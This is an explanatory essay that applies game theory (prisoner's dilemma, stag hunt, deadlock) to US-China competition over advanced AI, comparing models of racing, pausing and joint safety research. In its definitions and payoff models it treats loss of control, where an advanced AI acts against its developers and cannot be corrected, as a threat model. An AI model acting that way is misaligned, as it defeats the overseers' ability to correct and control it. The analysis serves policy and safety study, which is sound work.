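# Why rival states do not cooperate on AI safety, and what joint safety research could gain them

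## What is a non-cooperative equilibrium, and what does it have to do with AI?

A non-cooperative equilibrium is a set of choices, made without a binding agreement, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The term comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Nash's theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, and most people now call the result a Nash equilibrium. Writers on AI policy use the idea to describe the United States and China. They claim that each state may be doing the best it can against the other as it develops advanced AI, and that both still end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether they are right depends on what the two states want.

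The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses "non-cooperative" to mean only that the participants cannot make binding agreements. They may be on good terms, and may even cooperate if it suits each of them. Nash also ruled out communication. That condition does not fit states, which talk to each other all the time, but the lack of binding agreements does. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to hold them to their word, so the risk of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off.

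### The standing crowd

*Economic Analysis of Social Issues* (Grant, 2019) gives an everyday example. At a football game where everyone is sitting, one fan in the front row stands up to see better and blocks the two or three people behind her. They stand too and block another six or seven, and soon the whole stadium is standing and stays that way all afternoon. Nobody sees any better than when everyone was sitting, and everyone's back hurts.

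The fans are the *players*. Each has two *strategies*, to sit or to stand. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, as that player judges it. A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what everyone else is doing. Once the crowd is standing, the best response is to stand, because a fan who sits down alone sees only other people's backs. When every player is playing a best response, the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*.

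A crowd in which everyone sits is not an equilibrium, since any one fan could improve her view by standing. Yet Grant thinks the fans would probably vote to sit if they could. The crowd is therefore stuck standing, even though everyone would prefer that they all sat. This can happen without anyone being stupid, malicious or selfish. Players who each rationally pursue some other goal, even a noble one, can all achieve less of it than if they had not acted rationally. Calling an outcome an equilibrium means only that it is stable, not that it is good or that anybody likes it.

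A Macmillan textbook page pairs a photograph of a standing concert crowd with the hydrogen bomb, which few people wanted to develop but no one wanted the other side to develop first. Grant's remedy for the crowd is a fire marshal who orders everyone to sit, but states have no authority above them that can give such an order.

In the basic model, payoffs usually show only how a player ranks the outcomes. In an example from Osborne (2002), *An introduction to game theory*, payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 mean only that the player likes the third outcome best and the first least, not that the player likes the third much more than the second. Each player also chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice. Rival states face each other year after year, so the model leaves out some of their chances to reward or punish each other.

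### Three games

With two players and two strategies each, there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists label the strategies "cooperate" and "defect" and give each payoff a letter:

- R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each if both defect.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

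The order in which a player ranks R, S, T and P determines the game. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each cooperate by not arming or defect by arming. Each cell of the tables lists A's payoff first.

#### The prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country would most like to be the only one with weapons. Next best is that neither has them, then that both do, and worst of all is that only the other does. Suppose B refrains. A gets 2 by refraining and 3 by arming, so A arms. Suppose B arms. A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by arming, so A arms again. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. (The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. If both keep quiet they get a year each, and if both inform they get three years each, but one who informs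 alone goes free while the other serves four.)

A promise to refrain does not help, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. If B keeps its promise, A still does better by breaking its own. The two countries need an enforced agreement, with a penalty heavy enough to make arming alone worse than refraining together. They may be able to enforce it themselves. Oye emphasizes what he calls the shadow of the future: players who expect to meet again can respond to a defection by refusing to cooperate later, provided they can detect it.

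Early evidence suggests that repetition changes behaviour. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had colleagues play this game a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. Nash, who commented on a draft of the study, pointed out that this result did not make defection irrational in a game played only once.

#### The stag hunt: R > T > P > S

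| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. In the version for two countries, which Osborne gives as an alternative model of an arms race, arming costs more than it brings in if the other side has not armed. That swaps the top two places in the ranking and changes a good deal. If B refrains, A's best response is to refrain. If B arms, A's best response is to arm. There are now two equilibria, and both countries prefer the same one. (Some versions rank P level with T or above it, which makes no difference to this.)

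Nobody has to enforce an agreement in a stag hunt, because neither side wants to break it as long as it believes the other will keep it. How confident each side must be depends on the payoffs, which here must measure amounts and not just ranks. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 3*p* to A on average and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so refraining is better when *p* is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harsher version in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter left alone with the stag gets nothing. In that version, a hunter should hunt the stag only if she is more than three-quarters sure that her partner will too. So two countries can both want the good equilibrium, know that they both want it, and still fail to reach it because they doubt each other.

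#### Deadlock: T > P > R > S

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country arms whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint. Perhaps each thinks it will come out ahead, or wants the weapons for reasons that have little to do with the other. An agreement to refrain would lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1, so a diplomat would not help them by building trust or designing inspections.

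#### Telling the games apart

"Both arm" is an equilibrium in all three tables, so someone who watches two countries arm learns little about which game they are in. The games differ in how the countries rank outcomes that have not happened, and those rankings are hard to observe.

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts people apply them to. Oye draws from this the rule of thumb that an observer of a conflict should first suspect deadlock, and only then ask why the parties missed a shared gain. This is sensible advice about where to start, but showing that a particular rivalry is a deadlock also takes evidence about what the two sides want.

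The two sides need not have the same ranking. Suppose A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the stag hunt. B would refrain if A did, but B can work out that A will arm regardless, so B arms too. A strong enough temptation on one side can therefore leave both worse off than if both had refrained. According to Oye, deadlock results if even one side prefers mutual defection, however much the other wants a deal.

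Some popular writing uses the names of these games loosely. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. They tell the story of the hunters correctly, but they tie the term to a type of good, one that many people can use at once and that its owner can still withhold. Under the standard definition, whether a game is a stag hunt depends only on the ranking of the payoffs.

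### Slowing down together and working on safety together

"Cooperation on AI" can mean two things that people often run together.

One way for rival states to cooperate on AI safety is restraint, in which both either pause development for a time or pace it, going no faster than safety knowledge allows. The other is joint safety work, in which both contribute to research, testing or the analysis of accidents that makes AI systems safer. Much of AI safety research is *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers worry most about *loss of control*, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it. Safety research also includes tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and methods for checking that a developer keeps to an agreement.

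Restraint slows a state's AI development. Joint safety work takes staff time and perhaps reveals some secrets, but a state can do it while building as fast as ever. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a Cold War example. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, and neither side had to give up a warhead. That sharing went only one way. A better example of joint work is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the two superpowers worked together on ways of checking nuclear agreements.

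Two states can therefore be in two different games at once. They might be in deadlock over slowing down, because each wants powerful AI as soon as possible, yet both prefer more shared safety knowledge to less. If so, a failed attempt at a pause is weak evidence that a joint laboratory would also fail.

Some safety techniques, however, also make AI systems more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Joint work on such a technique could speed up the AI race. Joint work on verification tends to slow it, because states can more easily check whether their rivals are showing restraint.

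Bucknall and colleagues divide *cooperation* into two kinds, though they warn that scholars do not agree on these terms. *Coordination* means that parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI, without any joint effort to act on it. *Collaboration* means that parties pursue shared goals jointly. Their example is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies set up to study the risks of advanced AI.

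Under these definitions, restraint is normally coordination, because each state holds back its own programme. The American and Chinese presidents also coordinated when they agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, because each side could carry out the agreement at home without any joint meeting of engineers. Joint safety work is collaboration, which requires more contact between the two sides.

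### Why two players, and who is missing

Bucknall and colleagues call the United States and China "the two leading global AI powers", and most of the literature also focuses on these two countries. They have the largest economies and many of the most prominent AI companies. A two-player game is also easier to present, because it fits in a small table. Oye warns that cooperation gets harder as the number of players increases, so a two-player model may well make an agreement look easier to reach than it would be.

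The most obvious omission is other states. Babic and Wong point to Saudi Arabia's ambition to become the third-largest AI market, to France and Israel in specialised applications, and to India as a source of engineers. A third country that carried on at full speed could undermine a pause between the first two, much as one hunter who leaves his post loses the stag for everyone. It would do less damage to joint safety work, because two countries can produce something useful without a third.

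The two-player table, which gives each country a single choice to cooperate or defect, also leaves out companies and universities, and this probably makes relations look worse than they are. Researchers in the United States and China collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries. In the data on AI safety papers that Bucknall and colleagues use, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These data leave out 2023 and 2024, which are incomplete. In industry, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in 1998, introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a major advance in the design of neural networks. The two governments have worked together far less than their scientists have.

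Companies also complicate restraint, because they build most AI systems and compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. A government that agrees to slow down is promising that its firms will slow down too, though they may not want to.

Finally, the groups within a government may rank outcomes differently. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed that such conflicts can arise even within one person. In his example, a hungry shopper has a health-conscious side that wants a granola bar and a taste-conscious side that wants chocolate gelato. Both sides would accept orange sherbet as a compromise, but if each insists on its favourite, the shopper buys nothing, which both like less than the sherbet. The shopper is in a prisoner's dilemma between two sides of the same person. A trade ministry and a defence ministry could reach the same kind of deadlock over a country's AI policy, and a rival state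 would see a refusal to cooperate without knowing that neither ministry had quite wanted that. Oye's framework is compatible with such conflicts because it starts with whatever ranking emerges from domestic politics and treats it as the state's payoffs. This works well enough until the domestic fight changes the ranking.

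## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The AI race could be either, depending on how a state weighs the prize for winning against the risk of losing control of what it builds. If the risk looks small, the race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and a pact to pause would need enforcement. The race becomes a stag hunt if the risk looks large, and a pact would then need trust, perhaps a great deal of it, but not enforcement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong, contains a simple model that shows where one game turns into the other.

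### A model with three numbers

Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, or to pause. Three numbers describe what is at stake:

- *W* is what a state gains by winning the race with a system it can control. The loser gets −*W*, on the assumption that the winner takes its gains from the loser.
- *D* is the harm from loss of control. Both states get −*D*.
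- *p* is the probability that the winner loses control.

If both states pause, each gets a payoff of 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's system can do harm, because the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop anyone from building another.

A state that races alone is certain to finish first, so it gains *W* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *D* with probability *p*. Its average payoff is T = (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Its paused rival has the same risk of losing *D* and otherwise loses *W*, so S = −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If both race, each is as likely to gain *W* as to lose it when the winner keeps control. Those outcomes cancel on average, so P = −*pD*. If both pause, R = 0.

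Most of this ranking is fixed. Racing alone beats racing together by (1 − *p*)*W*, and racing together beats pausing alone by the same amount. Pausing together beats racing together as long as there is any danger. But racing alone beats pausing together only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below this threshold, called the switch point here, and a stag hunt when *p* is above it.

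If a state values winning at 1 and loss of control at −9, the switch point is 10%. The table shows one state's payoffs below and above that point.

| Outcome | Payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −*pD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses alone (S) | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −1.40 | −2.6 |

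At 5%, a state does better by racing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (0.50 versus 0) or races (−0.45 versus −1.40). Both states therefore race, and each gets −0.45 instead of the 0 it would get if both paused.

At a 20% risk, a state should pause if its rival pauses, because even an uncontested win is no longer worth the danger. If the rival races, the state should still race, because it faces the danger either way and pausing would only let the rival win.

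The switch point depends heavily on the ratio of *D* to *W*. If loss of control is as bad as winning is good, the switch point is 50%. If it is 99 times as bad, the switch point is 1%. The essay treats 9 as a conservative ratio, because after a loss of control people would no longer decide their own future and would probably die out. That seems reasonable for humanity as a whole, but less obviously so for the people who make the decision. One reader commented under the essay that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make *W* very large.

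### How sure must a state be of its rival?

Even in a stag hunt, a state should pause only if the probability *q* it assigns to its rival pausing is high enough.

A pause costs a state (1 − *p*)*W*, whatever the rival does. It removes a danger worth *pD*, but only if the rival pauses as well. Pausing is therefore the best reply when *q* × *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*q* > (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*).

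At *p* = 20% in the table, this threshold is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause, and should be indifferent at exactly 44%.

At the switch point, the formula gives 100%. The essay is correct that a 10% risk makes an agreement feasible when *D* is nine times *W*, because mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium there, but a state that put the risk at exactly 10% would have to be certain that its rival would pause before it paused itself. The author notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that, by the estimates of the people who run AI companies, cooperation with China should be possible. With a *D* of 9 and a risk of 10%, that cooperation would be possible but extremely fragile.

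The author also points out that the switch point does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. This is true, and a little surprising. The switch point compares racing alone with pausing together, and a state loses to its rival in neither case. But the trust a state needs does depend on how bad losing is, because a state that pauses alone loses for sure. If losing costs *L* instead of *W*, the required confidence becomes

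*q* > (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 ÷ [*pD* + (1 − *p*)(*L* − *W*)/2].

Here is what the formula gives if *W* is 1 and *D* is 9:

| Risk of losing control | Trust needed if losing costs 1 | Trust needed if losing costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |

The right-hand column is plausible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, treats a superintelligence that escapes American control as no better for China than one that gives the United States lasting dominance. A government with this view considers losing the race as bad as loss of control. It would want to be 80% sure that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself, while a government less worried about losing would need to be only 44% sure.

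*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the AI race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, how sure a state must be that the other will cooperate before it should do so itself depends on the payoffs, and the paper uses two sets of numbers. In its payoff table, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% sure that the other will.

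In their other example, an American government on the verge of superintelligence thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it goes ahead because that is the smaller risk. This is also a stag hunt, because the government would hold back if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

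A state also needs less trust in its rival if it makes losing the race less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the model, such measures bring *L* closer to zero. With *p* at 20%, a state that lost nothing by coming second would pause if it were at least 29% sure that its rival would too.

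### When it is neither game

Small changes to the assumptions produce other games. If losing hurts less than winning helps, the race can be a deadlock when the danger is very low, meaning both states prefer racing together to pausing together. For example, if *W* is 1, *D* is 9 and the payoff from losing is −0.5, this happens when *p* is below about 2.7%.

A lead can have the same effect on only the leading state. Suppose one state has a 75% chance of winning, losing is again worth −1, and *p* is 5%. If both states race, the outcome is worth slightly more than 0 to the leader on average, so it has no reason to sign a pact to pause. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If that gain outweighed the dangers, the race would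 again be a deadlock.

The model assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a state that joins a race adds nothing to the danger. The essay's author acknowledges in a comment that much changes if the loser's system can go wrong too. Suppose each state's system fails independently with probability *p*, and either failure ruins both states. Let *W* be 1, *D* be 9 and *p* be 20%. If both race, the chance of disaster is 36%, and each state gets −3.24. If only one races, the state that pauses gets −2.6. Pausing is now better whatever the rival does, so no trust is necessary. With the same *W* and *D*, this is true whenever *p* is above about 11%, and the game is a stag hunt only when *p* is between 10% and about 11%.

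In reality the two systems would probably fail for similar reasons, and the winner might shut down the loser's system before it did any harm. So the extra danger from a second racer is smaller than in this example, but it is unlikely to be zero. If there is any extra danger, the original model makes pausing look worse than it is.

### What speed buys, and for how long

The essay treats a pause as building nothing, whereas in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), each state chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less investment in safety. The report assumes that one of the two states is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to build AGI gets the larger payoff, but the other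 also gains because it can adopt the technology later. If either state accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict between the powers.

Which game the states are in depends on how much acceleration improves a state's chances. Let *x* be the chance that a baseline state beats an accelerating one, and let *G* be the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second. If its rival stays at the baseline, a state that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)*G*. If this is more than *c*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game structured like a stag hunt.

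Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating then gains a state 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Both states accelerate if the shared cost is 1, but both can stay at the baseline if it is 2. So despite its title, the report describes both games. It also shows, as the essay's model does not, that two states can care enormously about winning and still have little reason to accelerate if doing so barely changes who wins.

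Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, the states earn money from ordinary AI progress. In a repeated game, the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation. That threat is weaker here because the game ends when AGI arrives, so nobody can punish the state that won.

In the example above, with a shared cost of 1, a state that accelerates alone has a net gain of 0.2. If each state must keep the same pace throughout, mutual caution holds only if a state gains more from a round in which both are cautious than from one in which it accelerates alone. The difference must be about 0.02 if AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, 0.2 if the chance is one in two, and 1.8 if it is nine in ten. It is not clear that a round of mutual caution would ever bring the larger gain.

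If states can instead respond to a defection by accelerating permanently, the condition for cooperation is easier to meet. As long as AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, it is enough that both states do better when both are cautious than when both accelerate. In either version, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, so an early pact would be under the most strain when it mattered most.

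*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, is gloomier. In Root's starting model, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. He then adds powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and misaligned systems.

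Repetition makes cooperation harder in Root's model but can make it easier in the model from Abraham's team. Both effects are plausible, because more rounds give a state more chances to punish a rival but also more chances to fall behind. The two RAND papers and the LessWrong essay agree that cooperation becomes possible when the race threatens both sides enough to offset the reward for getting ahead.

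### A leader and a laggard

Most of these models treat the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one be ahead. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from nothing to winner-takes-all;
- the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and with what capabilities.

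A state that races has a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. A paused state can still win, which makes their "pause" closer to pacing than to stopping. (They treat safety as all or nothing, whereas in other models a state chooses how much safety to buy.)

The combinations of these variables fall into four regions. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", the states are in a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing assurances. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these boundaries, in multiples of a safe win:

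| | Stag hunt begins | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes 70%, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In this model, a pause is much easier to sustain when states are unsure what it takes to build superintelligence. A burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race, so they gain less from cutting corners. A pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

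The game changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If loss of control is about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races anyway. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes more risk. Reassurance from the leader would not help in this range, because the laggard already knows the leader will pause and races for that reason. If the harm from losing control is above that range, the laggard pauses too.

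I would not rely on the exact boundaries. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% comes from surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, and inferring 15% from those answers takes some judgement. The assumption that a pause removes all danger also favours pausing. But the case of the reckless laggard does not depend much on these choices, and models with two equal states cannot produce it.

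### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal over superintelligence would be extremely unstable because states could easily break out of it. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he says that a state that left the deal could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and that a lead of a few months might become permanent. He adds that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake. In the model's terms, whatever raises a government's estimate of *D* also raises its estimate of *W*, so the switch point may hardly move.

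In a 2026 social media post that the essay also quotes, Hunter Ash compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and it holds back because the other side would fire in return. But those who fear superintelligence think that building it is equivalent to firing it. A state that keeps its promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with, and if its rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it, the rival wins. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. He also thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

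These arguments are stronger together because each weakens one of the usual ways out of a prisoner's dilemma, punishment and inspection. If breakout is fast, punishment comes too late, and if a state can build in secret, inspection fails. Even a government that accepted every number in the stag hunt column would still need to be confident that its rival would cooperate, and a government that regards defeat as permanent might never be confident enough.

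### Replies to the breakout argument

Ash's switch point of 50% holds only if loss of control is no worse than winning is good. With any larger *D*, the switch point is lower. He is right that a paused state cannot retaliate, but in a stag hunt it doesn't have to, because the danger of the technology is itself a deterrent. A state that breaks out alone at *p* = 20% gets −1.0 on average even if no one retaliates. Breakout is therefore not always tempting, but this does not protect a state whose rival wrongly believes it can keep control of the technology.

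Katzke and Futerman accept the breakout argument's assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes building it more dangerous. A system that could overpower every army in the world could also overpower the state that built it, so losing control of it would be close to the worst possible outcome. The advantage would have to arrive abruptly, since rivals could match or attack a project that advanced slowly, and an abrupt jump leaves little time to work out how to control the system. So a larger *W* brings a larger *D* and a larger *p*. They also warn that a rival might go to war to stop the project, and that whoever controlled the system could take over their own country.

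This is a good reply to people who think the prize is overwhelming and the danger modest. But it does not prove that *D* and *p* rise fast enough to cross the switch point, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also assume that states mainly want to survive, but a state that wanted to dominate others might accept much worse odds.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. A small lead may not be enough for domination, and a large one may be hard to get. Rivals can steal a finished model, since AI companies reach only about the second or third of five security levels, and stopping a determined state would take the fifth. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or attack the data centres. IAPS argues, however, that a small lead could grow quickly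 once one side automates AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid growth would make it less likely that anyone stayed in control and could benefit from the lead. Evidence from earlier technologies cannot settle the disagreement, because none of them could improve itself.

Their paper also moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in three steps. In the initial prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers of a race lower the 2 to 1, but racing is still each state's best choice. Doubts about the decisive advantage then lower the 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Finally, the benefits of working together raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt.

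These numbers were chosen to illustrate rankings, so the table expresses the paper's conclusion more than it supports it. But the order of the steps matters, because persuading a government that a race would be a catastrophe for both sides is not enough to take it out of a prisoner's dilemma. The government has to believe that it would be worse off even if it raced alone.

Sabotage might serve as the second strike that Ash says is missing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to disable any project that looks likely to win. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes that either country could make a threat of sabotage credible without nuclear weapons.

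These replies seriously weaken the claim that the race *must* be a prisoner's dilemma. They are much weaker evidence that two suspicious governments in a stag hunt would manage to pause. A pause would depend on whether each government can see what the other is doing early enough to respond.

### States act on the payoffs they perceive

Governments choose based on their estimates of *W*, *D* and *p*, whereas the discussion so far has used the true values.

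Suppose that the true risk of losing control is 20% for whoever wins, with *W* at 1 and *D* at 9. The states are then in a stag hunt, and a pause would hold if they trusted each other. But suppose each state puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 20%. Each then expects 0.50 from racing alone, 0 from a mutual pause, −1.05 from a mutual race and −2.6 from pausing alone. That is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race, and each gets a true average payoff of −1.8. This can happen without greed or hostility if each government thinks its own people are more careful than the other side's, as governments often do.

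Two governments may race even if both estimate the danger correctly. Suppose both put the risk at 20%, but each wrongly believes that the other puts it at 5%. Each then expects its rival to race whatever happens, and the best reply to a racing rival is to race. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress a *shared* assessment of the risks, together with ways to verify what the other side is doing. Their model assumes that both states see the risks and rewards alike, and they acknowledge that it leaves out differing perceptions.

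Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that starts to race may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid defeat, and that talk of a race may have the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving towards a pause. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and a statement that year in which the heads of several AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These events show that officials had heard of the danger, but they are weaker evidence about the payoffs. A government can sign a declaration and fund a testing institute without much weakening its position in the race, so it might do both even if it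 thought *p* was well below the switch point. The LessWrong essay mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" risks, but its author does not know what to make of this.

Governments faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb, but their perception of the risk was closer to the truth. Some physicists on the American bomb project feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists, later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, meaning that *D* was vastly larger than *L*. The physicists calculated that the probability was very small and went ahead. A German physicist with the same equations would have reached the same answer. Nobody has an equation for the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, so two governments can look at the same evidence, estimate that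 chance at 5% and 20%, and the first can see a prisoner's dilemma where the second sees a stag hunt.

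## How does rivalry lower each side's safety effort?

Rivalry lowers safety effort when precautions slow development and the first side to finish takes most of the reward. Each side gives up a little safety for a better chance of winning, but its rival does the same, so neither gains an advantage and the danger is greater. How much safety effort falls depends on how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions, how badly it wants to avoid losing, and how much of its rival's work it can see.

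The models in the previous section mostly gave a state two choices, to race or to pause. But a developer also decides how long to test a system before using it and how many of its best people should work on safety. Other models therefore let each side choose its level of safety or how fast it develops AI.

### Skill minus caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, which later researchers have extended, of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

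A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the gain is *ε* × *se*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

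*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

(If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.)

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but its average payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

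In this model, both teams choose complete safety if enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding teams raises the risk of disaster. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%.

### Does safety really slow a developer down?

The scoring rule assumes that any increase in safety slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader of the paper objected that a system must be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, a drone that sometimes attacks its own side is of little use to an army.

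To include this objection in the model, suppose that half of all safety work makes the system useful enough to make up for the effort it takes, so that a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. The equilibrium safety level then doubles, and in the first example the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero. If all safety work made up for its effort in this way, no team would have a reason to skimp on it.

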